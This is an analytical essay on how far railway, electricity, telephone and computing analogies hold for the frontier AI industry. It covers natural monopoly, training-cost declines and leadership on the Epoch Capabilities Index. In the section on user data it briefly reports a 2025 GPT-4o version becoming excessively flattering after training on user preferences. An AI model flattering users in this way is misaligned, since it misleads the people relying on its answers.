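# Where historical technology-stack analogies fail for frontier AI

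## The comparison with earlier technologies

A technology-stack analogy is an argument that one industry will develop as an earlier one did, because the two have similar layers and economics. Forecasts about artificial intelligence rely heavily on such arguments. Writers compare AI companies with railways, electric utilities, telephone monopolies, IBM in its mainframe years, the makers of personal computers, and the firms that run phone and web platforms. They then infer from the comparison how many suppliers will survive, what the product will cost, or whether governments will need to regulate it.

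Most of these forecasts concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A company that sells one depends on a long chain of other companies, and a comparison with an earlier technology can look strong or weak depending on which part of the chain the writer considers.

### The AI stack

A technology stack is the set of layers that make up an industry, each of which uses the one below. In AI, the bottom layer is chips, which Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes. The next layer is data centres and cloud computing. Amazon and Microsoft fill large buildings with processors and rent out their use. Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use that capacity to produce models. Applications, such as the code editor Cursor, use a model for a particular purpose. The last layer is distribution, the channels through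 which applications reach people. Apple controls one through the iPhone, and Microsoft controls another through Windows.

One company can occupy several layers. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models and reaches users through its search engine and Android phones. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, found that large American firms operate across the whole AI supply chain, according to Central Banking's *US firms dominate entire AI supply chains*.

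Accounts of the stack also differ in what they count as a layer. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, described AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2026 as a five-layer cake of energy, chips, computing infrastructure, models and applications. Gambacorta and Shreeti, in *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, leave out energy and count training data instead. The list in Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026) includes developer tools and distribution channels. The choice of layers affects which earlier technology AI seems to resemble. Starting with power stations makes AI look like a utility, while ending with distribution makes it look like a phone platform. Quartz remarked that Huang's lower layers feel less like software than like "national plumbing".

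Four more terms recur in these debates. Training is the process that produces a model. The developer runs large amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions improve. Most of the cost of training comes before the first sale. Inference is running the trained model to answer a request. Every request costs money to answer, and developers usually charge per million tokens (pieces of text). Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters others can download and run, whether or not the developer has published its data and training code.

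Frontier AI is easy to compare with earlier technologies partly because the parallels in business history are obvious. Training is like laying railway track, inference like running the trains, distillation like cloning a rival's computer, and open weights like open-source software.

### The usual precedents

| Earlier industry | What happened | Prediction for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | Investors overbuilt and many lost their money, but trains went on using the track | A crash would leave useful infrastructure behind |
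| Electricity | Power reached almost every building, often from a regulated local monopoly | AI will become a utility |
| Telephone | A single network came to serve each area | One firm, or very few, will supply frontier models |
| Fibre-optic cable | Carriers laid far more than customers needed, and bandwidth became cheap | Overbuilding will make computing power cheap |
| Mainframes | Customers had written their software for IBM's machines and found it costly to leave | Businesses will stay with their first AI supplier |
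| Personal computers | Rivals built compatible copies of IBM's machine and sold them for less | Followers will copy the leading models and take the profit |
| Phone and web platforms | A handful of firms came to control access to users | Whoever owns the channel to the user will control AI |

IBM appears twice in the table, with opposite results. Its mainframe customers stayed, while its personal computer lost the market to copies. The two machines came from the same company and country less than twenty years apart, so a general resemblance to IBM is not enough to predict which outcome to expect for OpenAI. *What Past Computing Breakthroughs Teach Us About AI*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, begins from the claim that "all revolutions follow a certain pattern", which is hard to reconcile with IBM's two outcomes. A forecaster has to identify what was specific to each business that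 produced its result.

### How an argument from analogy works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the standard philosophical form of such arguments. A source case and a target case are known to be alike in certain respects, and the source has some further feature, so the argument concludes that the target has that feature too, or a similar one. In the telephone argument, the source is the telephone network and the target is frontier AI. Both need heavy spending before the first customer pays. The telephone business settled into one network per area, so the argument concludes that frontier AI will settle on one supplier. At best, the similarities give this conclusion some support.

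John Maynard Keynes supplied the vocabulary for analyzing analogies in 1921. Known likenesses between the source and the target are the positive analogy, and known differences are the negative analogy. Nobody yet knows whether the remaining facts about the source have counterparts in the target. These facts make up the neutral analogy, and predictions always come from them. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse later arranged analogies in a table with one column for the source and one for the target. Each row shows a likeness between the two cases, and each column shows the relations within one case, especially cause and effect.

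Counting likenesses and differences row by row is a poor way to judge an analogy, because a real likeness may have no bearing on the conclusion. The encyclopedia repeats an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, in which "has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but that is no reason to conclude that congruent line segments do.

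Dedre Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983) offered a better account of which similarities matter in an analogy. A battery is like a reservoir because both store potential energy and release it to do work. Both also tend to be cylindrical, and they differ in size, but neither fact affects the strength of the analogy. Gentner argued that people who understand an analogy discard the attributes of objects and carry over the relations between them. She called their preference for relations connected in a system over isolated ones the systematicity principle.

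Systematicity is still not enough, because a close structural match can include a cause that works against the conclusion. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars is frozen too, so it matches Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. But cold hinders life, so the analogy gives stronger support for life on early Mars, despite the poorer match.

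Hesse requires that the feature an argument carries over be causally connected to the known similarities, and that nothing essential to that connection turn out to be missing in the target. Physicists once modelled heat on the flow of a fluid. Hesse held that this analogy became unacceptable when they learned that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids. Paul Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning* (2009) sets a similar but more general requirement that a good argument state a clear relationship in the source case, and that this relationship be capable of holding elsewhere. The critic's job is then to look for a critical disanalogy, which is a difference that breaks that relationship.

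An analogy can support a good inference even when no causal link is known. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metal, and inferred that lightning would also strike pointed rods. He knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction to points, but he could test his inference by experiment. Forecasters of the AI industry cannot run such an experiment, and they have only a handful of earlier industries to compare, with conflicting outcomes. With so few cases, knowing what caused those outcomes is almost the only way to tell which similarities are relevant.

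An analogy with an earlier technology therefore fails when a causal premise is missing, meaning a fact that produced the earlier outcome and must also hold for AI if the comparison is to support a prediction. Surface differences don't defeat an analogy, but which differences count as surface ones depends on the prediction. For example, the fact that railways are steel and models are software is irrelevant to the claim that both industries must spend heavily before they earn anything. It matters a good deal to the claim that an AI crash would leave useful assets behind, because track lasts for decades. The conclusion of a failed analogy may still come true for other reasons, so AI could end up with a single supplier even if the comparison with telephones fails.

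An analogy can also fail because its historical premise is wrong. Some argue that AI should be lightly regulated because the early internet flourished under light regulation. Brookings rejects that history and says that government money paid for the early internet and rules kept it open: a 1956 antitrust settlement opened AT&T's patents, IBM began selling software separately from hardware in 1969, and telephone companies had to carry other people's traffic on equal terms. If that is right, rules produced the success that the argument attributes to their absence. Brookings also makes a sweeping claim of its own, that transformative technologies "consistently follow a pattern" of openness, consolidation and public correction. This claim needs a causal explanation as much as the claim about light regulation does.

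Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that analogical reasoning has no universal formal schema, so each analogy has to be checked against the facts of the particular cases. Historians who advise governments have a practical routine for this. In their 1986 book *Thinking in Time*, Richard Neustadt and Ernest May told officials to write down what they knew, what was unclear and what they were presuming, and then to list the likenesses and differences between the present and any past case that somebody had invoked. In May's version, as given in the Belfer Center's *Applied History Manifesto*, you write the analogy at the top of a sheet of paper, draw a line down the middle, and consult a historian if you cannot find at least three entries for each side. The model case is the Cuban Missile Crisis. According to Donato's *A Framework for Foresight* (2024), President Kennedy's advisers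 kept the comparison between a surprise American air strike and Pearl Harbor, which helped persuade Kennedy against the strike, and dropped comparisons with Suez and the Berlin blockade.

May's two columns do not show which entries matter. Colvin and Fourie (2026), in *Histories That Matter*, solve this problem by asking the analyst to name the mechanism that is supposed to carry over from past to present. They also ask the analyst to offer rival analogies and to be candid about uncertainty.

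### "AI is the new electricity"

The electricity comparison shows how much an analogy depends on the mechanism. KOCPC (2026) reported that Huang, in a March 2026 essay, urged the industry to regard AI as indispensable infrastructure, like electricity and the internet. Futurum Group's *Five Layers of the AI Cake* (2026) describes the industry's "massive, concentrated capital expenditure" as the birth of a utility on a par with the electric grid.

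May's two-column list of similarities and differences is easy to fill in for electricity and AI. Both industries spend heavily on facilities and equipment, sell to customers in nearly every trade, and deliver over a network. But AI developers own no wires into the customer's building, their products differ in quality, and their main equipment ages much faster than a dam. These comparisons don't yet support a prediction, because "the new electricity" can mean at least three things.

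The comparison with electricity may imply that governments should regulate AI as a utility. Governments regulated electricity this way largely because of the wires. A second company running cable down the same street would have added its full cost without much increasing the amount of electricity sold, so one company served each district, and the state controlled its rates because customers had nowhere else to go. Frontier AI developers, however, compete for the same customers over internet connections those customers already have. Training costs might justify utility regulation if one developer could serve the whole market at a lower cost than several, but establishing that requires evidence about AI's own costs, not a comparison with electricity. Futurum Group bases the comparison on the scale of spending, which doesn't settle the question either. Aircraft makers and oil companies also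 spend enormous sums, and governments don't regulate their prices as they do those of a grid operator.

The comparison with electricity may also mean that AI will spread through the whole economy. Electricity spread because the same current could power lamps, looms and lifts, and this reading assumes that AI is similarly versatile. It is a much stronger reading. Brookings describes AI as a general-purpose technology that enables other innovations, and the range of work people already give to a single model supports that description. But factories took decades to reorganise around the electric motor, so anyone who uses electricity to predict the spread of AI should either expect a similar delay or explain why offices will reorganise faster.

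The third reading is that AI will be cheap. Electricity became cheap as larger and better generators cut the cost of each unit. A kilowatt-hour is also the same whoever makes it, so a large buyer with a choice of supplier could shop on price alone. AI's cost per unit could plausibly fall too, but its output is less likely to be interchangeable, because a customer with a hard problem will not accept a weak model's answer as a substitute for a strong one's.

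Electricity had all three outcomes, which makes the slogan sound like a single claim. But the outcomes had separate causes, so AI could have any one of them without the others. Accepting that AI will spread as widely as electric light does not, by itself, give an official a reason to set its prices.

### Calling AI unprecedented

Colvin and Fourie think that rejecting analogy outright discards too much, and that decision-makers will keep thinking with history anyway, but less openly. Neustadt and May went further and held that even a radically new situation always has some past analogue, provided one is clear about the likenesses and differences, as Silberzahn and Jones' *The use of history for business decision makers* (2011) explains. That seems too strong, but treating AI as unprecedented would leave few other ways to reason about it. Easwaran's review of *By Parallel Reasoning* points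 out that arguments from analogy are much weaker than deductive or statistical ones, and that people typically use them when they do not yet understand a subject well enough for anything better. The frontier AI industry is a single case and only a few years old, so there is little basis for statistical arguments about it.

The financial crisis of 2008 shows how discarding precedent can lead to bad forecasts. Many people expected a quick recovery. Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, economists who had assembled a database of 350 financial crises over eight centuries, warned that recessions after such crises last much longer than ordinary ones, and that American growth could suffer for another five to seven years. The Belfer Center judges that they were right. It also credits Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve and a student of the Great Depression, with acting faster because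 he recognised the kind of panic he was facing. Colvin and Fourie caution that the Depression analogy risked hiding important differences between the 1930s and 2008.

Much about AI may be new, but the novelty is mostly in one layer of the stack. Brookings calls AI "programmable cognition", a technology that produces decisions and increasingly actions, which telephone exchanges did not do. In the other layers, chips still come from factories that take years to build, data centres still need power, and Apple still decides which assistant comes with an iPhone.

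## Training costs and natural monopoly

The prediction that frontier AI will end up with one supplier, or very few, usually rests on cost. An AI developer pays for training before it makes its first sale, just as a railway company pays for track. After that, each additional answer or passenger costs little.

### What makes a monopoly natural

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve at lower total cost than two or more firms could. In symbols, the condition is

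C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

where Q1 and Q2 are the quantities that two separate firms would supply, and C is the cost of supplying a given quantity. Economists call costs that meet this condition subadditive.

Suppose a rail line between two towns costs $100 million to build and $1 for each ton it carries, and customers want to move 10 million tons. One company can do the work for $110 million. If two companies each build a line and split the freight, the total rises to $210 million, because the second line costs another $100 million and moves no extra freight. Each company can then win customers by cutting its price towards $1 a ton, but at that price neither recovers what it spent on building. An investor who foresees this won't pay for the second line, so the first company keeps the route to itself.

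High fixed costs alone don't create a natural monopoly. If one line could carry only 5 million tons, the towns would need two lines anyway. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, make the same point about a ping-pong ball factory, and add that airlines and power plants look like natural monopolies but have turned out not to be.

The definition of natural monopoly has also changed. Knowledge Problem's *Economic Foundations*, a history of the theory, traces the older version to Paul Samuelson's 1948 textbook, which required average cost to fall over the whole relevant range of demand. The newer condition, subadditivity, requires only that one firm can supply the market at a lower total cost than several firms could, which can remain true even after the firm's average cost begins to rise. McNish (2026) complains that theory turned natural monopoly into a "unicorn" that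 nobody finds in the real world, and proposes a five-part test for deciding which products to regulate as natural monopolies.

### The case for a single AI supplier

Tejas Narechania, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) that some machine-learning applications may be natural monopolies, and cited railways, electric grids and telephone networks as precedents for regulating them. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, extended the argument to large general-purpose models. It runs roughly as follows:

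1. Training a leading model has a high fixed cost.
2. Answering one more request costs little, so the average cost of an answer falls as requests increase.
3. Requests give the developer data that improve the model, and a better model attracts more users, who supply more data.
4. So one developer, or a few, can serve the market at lower cost and with a better product than many could.

Evidence of high fixed costs has grown with each generation of models. Narechania and Sitaraman cite reports that each training run for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost $10 million to $12 million. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. They conclude that only one or a few foundation models may emerge for each class of application, such as language or image generation.

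In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), written when GPT-4 had a clear technical lead, Vipra and Korinek also expected the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly. Their revised paper, *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), adds that one model can edit prose, plan a holiday and check computer code, so a single training bill covers products in many industries. But by then 16 laboratories had models that ranked above the original GPT-4, and the revised paper describes competition as fierce and treats concentration as a risk for the future.

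Goldstein and Salib object that this literature, including a 2024 RAND report by Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk, predates two important developments. One is reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. The other is the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose open-weight V3 model, released in late 2024, reportedly cost just over $5 million to train. The objection is fair for Narechania's work but less fair for Korinek and Vipra's revision, which appeared after OpenAI had previewed its first reasoning model, though before V3.

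DeepSeek's breakthrough changed the emphasis of the argument. In *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, written afterward, Sitaraman describes the model layer as more competitive than chips or cloud computing. He still wants government intervention, but many of his proposals concern those lower layers.

### Training costs compared with the market

Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, argue that training costs are too small relative to the market to shut out competitors. They cite speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train, and put the cost of running ChatGPT for all its users at perhaps $5 billion. OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025.

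By the same calculation as for railways, Goldstein and Salib's figures imply that one developer could train a model and serve every customer for $6 billion. Two developers, each with its own $1 billion model and half the customers, would spend $7 billion in total. Costs are subadditive, so if the two models are interchangeable, AI still meets the textbook definition of a natural monopoly. But the second developer raises total cost by only 17 percent, compared with 91 percent for the second railway. Goldstein and Salib have a good argument that competition wastes little, but that is a different claim from the one in their title.

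The $1 billion may also be too low. Korinek and Vipra point out that estimates of training cost usually cover only the final run and leave out the trial runs before it. Goldstein and Salib attribute the losses of frontier companies mainly to research, development and growth, but a company that needs research to have a competitive model next year should count that research as a fixed cost. If the true fixed cost were $10 billion, one developer would spend $15 billion and two would together spend $25 billion, or 67 percent more. That is much closer to the railway, and $13 billion of revenue would not cover even one developer's costs.

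These cost calculations treat all models as the same product. Goldstein and Salib think customers distinguish between models because one may write better code while another solves more mathematics problems, and some customers will pay for both. A single supplier would then save money on training but serve some of those customers worse. Freight customers have no similar reason to want two railway lines between the same towns.

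### The cost of catching up

Goldstein and Salib's main reply concerns fast followers, developers that match a frontier capability months later, usually at lower cost. They claim that training the world's best model is enormously expensive, but training an equally good one six months later is cheap.

Part of the saving comes from better training methods, which reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability. If the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of r each year, a model that cost F at first costs F divided by r to the power t after t years. After six months, that is F divided by the square root of r. For a model that cost $1 billion, the results are:

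| Yearly fall in cost (r) | Cost after 6 months | Cost after 12 months | Time until it costs a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $580 million | $330 million | 25 months |
| 6 times | $410 million | $170 million | 15 months |
| 60 times | $130 million | $17 million | 7 months |

The rate of 3 is the best supported. Goldstein and Salib take it from Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, who estimated that the requirement halves every eight months, or falls by a factor of 2.8 each year. That estimate dates from March 2024, before reasoning models, and later training methods may have improved faster or slower.

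DeepSeek V3's training cost suggests a rate nearer 6. The model outperformed GPT-4 for about a twentieth of the reported training cost and came out 21 months later, which implies that costs fell by a factor of about 5.5 a year. But the two models come from different companies, and DeepSeek's figure excludes the cost of the research behind the final run. Elsewhere in their essay, Goldstein and Salib inconsistently put V3 at a tenth of GPT-4's cost and only a year behind, which would imply a rate of 10. None of their figures supports a rate of 60, so the last row only illustrates an extreme case.

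At the best-supported rate, a follower that matches the leader after six months pays more than half of what the leader paid. For the follower to pay only a tenth that soon, costs would have to fall 100-fold per year (r = 100). Matching the leader can fairly be called cheap after one or two years. A follower may save more than the formula implies, because it can learn from published methods or use distillation. Goldstein and Salib argue that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's work without paying for the original research.

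A follower can also save money by accepting a slightly weaker model. Capability rises as a power law of training compute, so each further improvement requires multiplying the compute rather than adding a fixed amount. If doubling a model's score takes 1,000 times the compute, a developer with half the leader's compute would reach 93 percent of the leader's score, and one with a tenth would reach 79 percent. This may explain cheap competition better than the six-month delay does, provided customers will accept a model with 79 percent of the leader's score.

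### Work that only the best model can do

Goldstein and Salib imagine that the cost of laying rail had halved every eight months in the nineteenth century. A $100 million line would have cost about $4.4 million three years later, and a newcomer could easily have undercut the first company. But the newcomer's trains would have reached the same town, whereas a developer that matches a three-year-old model is selling something many customers no longer want.

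If the most valuable work goes only to the best model, companies with cheaper models compete for the rest. For example, a company that uses AI to find a fault in its software gains little from a cheaper model that can't find it. Goldstein and Salib partly accept this, saying that a leader can still charge monopoly prices for tasks that its model can do and no open-weight model can. The revenue from those tasks matters more to the leader than their number.

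Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, build the objection into a mathematical model of the industry. In their model, demand for a firm's AI depends on its capability relative to rivals', so one firm's progress reduces the value of another's existing system even if that system works as well as before. They also argue that economic usefulness can grow with scale even while technical scores show diminishing returns. If so, a model with 79 percent of the leader's score could earn far less than 79 percent of its revenue. Both claims are assumptions of their theory, not measurements of what customers paid.

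Korinek and Vipra's figures, however, suggest that the leading models were close substitutes for everyday requests. On a leaderboard where users compare two answers and vote for the better one, OpenAI's top model in November 2024 had about a 58 percent chance of beating the top model from Anthropic, which ranked fourth among the leading laboratories. But these votes are weak evidence of demand from a pharmaceutical company or a bank with a problem that only one model can solve, and that demand could determine whether the leader earns enough to extend its lead.

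### Data from users

Narechania and Sitaraman argue that data creates a network effect, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as others use it. One person's requests to ChatGPT may help OpenAI train a better model for other users, whereas a new telephone subscriber makes other people's telephones more useful directly, by being someone they can call.

Goldstein and Salib reply that user data no longer contributes much to improving models. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems, software checks the answers, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful reasoning more likely. This requires good problems, virtual environments for the model to work in, and a reliable way of rewarding success, little of which comes from users. Training too much on users' preferences can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025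 when a version of GPT-4o became excessively flattering. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry* (2026) also argues that fears of monopoly through data are overstated, and Korinek and Vipra had already written that user data was not the main source of gains in quality.

Goldstein and Salib admit that user data could matter again. A model learning an electrician's work, for example, might need to watch through a camera and direct a person's hands. Replacing user data with engineered virtual environments weakens the network effect, but it also adds a fixed cost that they don't discuss. A developer has to pay for the environments however many customers it has.

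Zhang and Zhang show how user data could still concentrate the market. In their model, better AI attracts more use, use produces private feedback data, and the data improve the next version. Old data lose their value over time. If firms learn from new data slowly enough, rivals of equal size can coexist. If the learning rate is above a certain threshold, a small lead grows until one firm takes the market, even without predatory pricing or barriers to entry. Data and computing power are complements in the model, so a rival can't make up for missing data by buying more chips.

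The threshold is useful, but it doesn't show which side the industry is on. Zhang and Zhang's simulations can't show this either, because they contain the same mechanisms as the equations. Korinek and Vipra cite work by the economist Joshua Gans in which the lagging firm gains the advantage if returns to additional data fall quickly enough. Given how developers now train their models, user data looks like a weak reason to expect a monopoly.

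Korinek and Vipra describe another feedback loop, which doesn't depend on customers. A laboratory with the best internal model can use it to write code and speed up work on the next one. If progress doesn't become harder too quickly, the leader could draw further ahead with each model. Reinforcement learning doesn't weaken this loop, and a follower that waits for the leader's public release starts with a weaker model than the one the leader is using internally.

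### Paying for each new generation

A railway company builds its line once and uses it for decades. If the line cost $100 million, a newcomer has to spend that much to compete with a company that has already spent it and can cut its prices almost to running cost. An AI developer has that protection only until the next leading model replaces the current one, because the incumbent and the newcomer both have to pay to train the new model. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three on a leaderboard based on user votes within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra take as a sign that the frontier is open to anyone willing to spend enough.

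Only developers that can keep paying the recurring cost of training can stay at the frontier. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier systems has grown by a factor of about 3.1 a year. Suppose customers pay developers $20 billion a year more than the cost of running the models, and staying at the frontier costs each developer $2 billion a year. The market can then support ten developers. If the cost per developer triples to $6 billion, the market can support three, and if it triples again to $18 billion, only one. All ten could stay in business only if revenue above running costs grew as fast as training costs.

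Companies that follow the leader also face this growth in costs. If the trend continued for three years, the cost of training a frontier model would rise from $1 billion to $30 billion, and the cost of matching it six months later would rise from $580 million to about $17 billion. Korinek and Vipra expect the growth to slow eventually, since no industry can outgrow the economy forever, but they are unsure whether training costs or expected profits will rise faster in the meantime. They think rising costs helped push some smaller companies out of the competition in 2024. Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff as part of a $650 million licensing deal, Amazon made a similar arrangement with Adept, and Google made one with Character.ai.

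Goldstein and Salib think some concentration is useful. They read the work of the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt as showing that innovation is greatest when firms face enough competition to keep improving but not so much that they can't profit from their improvements. A few frontier developers could earn high profits briefly before followers competed them away, which would give the leaders a reason to innovate again. Goldstein and Salib therefore oppose regulating AI prices and quality the way governments regulate utilities. They argue that many companies should be free to make expensive bets because even experts disagree about which research will succeed.

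This argument works only if the temporary profit is large enough to pay for the next model. In one scenario the two describe for 2045, four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year but keep about 1 percent of it, or $100 billion, as profit because competition holds prices close to running costs. A training bill that starts at $1 billion and grows 3.1 times a year would pass that amount in just over four years. Training costs would have to stop growing long before 2045, or the companies would need wider margins than the scenario allows.

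The railway analogy does not show that AI will have a single supplier, because past spending on a model protects its developer for one generation of models at most. It is more plausible that there will be a few frontier developers, but this depends on training costs continuing to grow at least as fast as the money available to pay them. *Regulating AI as a Natural Monopoly*, a handout for an interview with Narechania, also allows for this outcome, which it calls "natural oligopoly".

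## How long a lead lasts

Model generations, the intervals between one leading model and the next, have become short, which invites an inference from the history of computing:

1. In earlier industries, a new generation of products often displaced the firm that had led the previous one.
2. New generations of frontier models arrive every few weeks or months.
3. So no AI developer will stay ahead for long.

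How long a lead lasts depends on what "ahead" means. A model is ahead if it is more capable than any other model on offer. Its developer can stay ahead for much longer by replacing it with a better one. A different firm may have most of the customers and revenue.

OpenAI lost the top score on a leading index for about three weeks after Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the effect on the company's internal metrics had been "less than feared", according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal ‘code red’*. A developer may not even want most customers to use its best model. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it still recommended the older Opus 5.5 for everyday tasks, although Fable did better on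 nearly every test the company ran.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Single tests are poor tools for comparing models released years apart, because the later models eventually score close to 100 percent. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI publishes, gets around this by combining results from more than 50 tests, or benchmarks. For each benchmark, an S-shaped curve relates a model's general capability to the score it should get. In its simplest form the curve is

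expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch AI doesn't set the difficulties by hand. It infers them statistically from the results of models that took some of the same benchmarks.

The index's scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In theory, ten points represent the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time.

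Each score has an error bar. Most models have results on only some of the benchmarks (the minimum is four), and a benchmark score near 0 or 100 percent reveals little about capability. Developers can tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks, which makes it look more capable than it is. Adding a model or benchmark means recalculating the whole index, so a model can gain or lose first place months after its release.

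### Leading models and leading firms

GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. The second-longest lead was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. Epoch AI counts 17 new leaders from February 2024 to June 2026, with a median of about seven weeks at the top.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two readings of this record: rivals needed a long time to match GPT-4, and competition has become much fiercer since. The second doesn't necessarily follow, because a firm can shorten its own models' time at the top by releasing improvements more often. Grouping the record-setting models by firm gives a different result.

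| Firm | Models with the top score | Period | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 to February 2024 | 352 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | February to April 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | April to June 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June to September 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | September 2024 to March 2025 | 194 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March to April 2025 | 22 |
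| OpenAI | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | April to November 2025 | 216 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November to December 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | December 2025 to June 2026 | 180 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | From June 2026 | At least 54 |

OpenAI had the top score on 1,014 of the 1,183 days to 9 June 2026, or 86 percent. The top model changed 17 times. Nine of those changes passed the lead to a different firm, and in the other eight OpenAI replaced its own model. OpenAI's share is still 80 percent without GPT-4's long run. Before Fable 5, every rival that took the top score lost it to OpenAI in less than three months.

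Fable 5 was still first in Epoch AI's table at the beginning of August 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5 had both scored just below it. Globaia, which charts the same index, shows Claude Fable 5.2 first in November with a score of 174. OpenAI led for about 81 percent of the whole period if its GPT-6 Astra was first from its release in early September until Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, or 76 percent if Astra never led.

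Anthropic's latest lead may not have lasted the month. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra later in November, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a 5.5-point lead over Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. But OpenAI chose the benchmark, and its points are not on the same scale as ECI points.

Other indexes can have different leaders. In early September 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Fable 5.1 first and GPT-6 Astra second. Google was behind six other developers, less than a year after Gemini 3 Pro had led the ECI. Fable 5.1 and Astra tied at 53 in the next version of the Artificial Analysis index.

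### What the error bars do to the count

The 17 changes include every case in which a new model's estimated score exceeded the old leader's, however small the margin. Claude 3 Opus, for example, passed GPT-4 by 0.3 points, when GPT-4's 90 percent interval ran from 120.8 to 130.1. In only two of the 17 changes was the new leader's interval entirely above the old leader's. Both of those new leaders were OpenAI models, o1-mini in September 2024 and o1 that December.

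If a challenger takes the lead only when its whole interval lies above the incumbent's, the leading model in Epoch AI's figures changes six times instead of 17, and OpenAI's share to June 2026 rises to 91 percent. No Anthropic model ever leads, and the only rival model that does is Gemini 3 Pro.

Under that rule, the incumbent, usually OpenAI, keeps the lead in every tie. If OpenAI leads only on days when one of its models has an interval entirely above every rival's, its share falls to between 19 and 24 percent, depending on whether one counts Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, whose interval is unusually wide. This second rule is too strict, since two models can differ even if their intervals overlap. The data show that OpenAI was usually at or near the top, but they can't establish that it was truly ahead 86 percent of the time.

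Recalculating the scores adds to the doubt because it can change which model ranks higher. An earlier edition from Epoch AI put Gemini 3 Pro two points above GPT-5.2, while the later one puts it slightly below. Editions also differ on whether Fable 5 passed GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026. ProPakistani reported Fable 5 ahead by 161 to 160, but the table published with the tenure figures puts GPT-5.5 Pro 0.3 points ahead.

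### When a new generation displaced the firm

Intel released the 386, 486 and Pentium processors between 1985 and 1993. Each made the one before it obsolete, but Intel kept its lead. Buyers mostly wanted each new chip to run their existing software faster, and Intel's engineers and factories carried over from one generation to the next. Intel missed out when demand grew for phones, where battery life mattered more and manufacturers chose processors based on Arm designs.

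Games consoles have had longer generations, often five years or more, and less stable leadership. Sony's PlayStation overtook Nintendo in the 1990s and the PlayStation 2 kept the lead, but Nintendo's Wii then outsold the PlayStation 3. A new console often can't run the previous one's games, so players and game studios have a reason to choose again.

The best-known case of displacement is the disk-drive industry, which Clayton Christensen described in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). Established drive makers were good at improvements their existing customers wanted, even technically difficult ones, but did poorly with smaller drives. These at first held less data and cost more per megabyte, so they were no use to mainframe manufacturers, but they suited makers of minicomputers and, later, of desktop and portable computers. New firms grew by selling to these customers, improved their drives,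 and eventually took much of the older market as well. Seagate, which had grown by selling 5.25-inch drives for desktop computers, built 3.5-inch prototypes early but held them back because its main customers showed little interest. Meanwhile, Conner Peripherals sold 3.5-inch drives to makers of portable computers.

So a new generation tended to replace the leading firm's product, but not the firm itself, when the same customers wanted more of the same quality. It threatened the firm when customers had to choose again, or when new customers wanted something the firm had neglected.

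Most generations of AI models so far resemble Intel's chip generations. The same customers buy the new model, often for the same work, and the developer keeps its researchers and data centres. Reasoning models changed the method in 2024, but OpenAI introduced them, and they produced the two clearest jumps in the ECI record.

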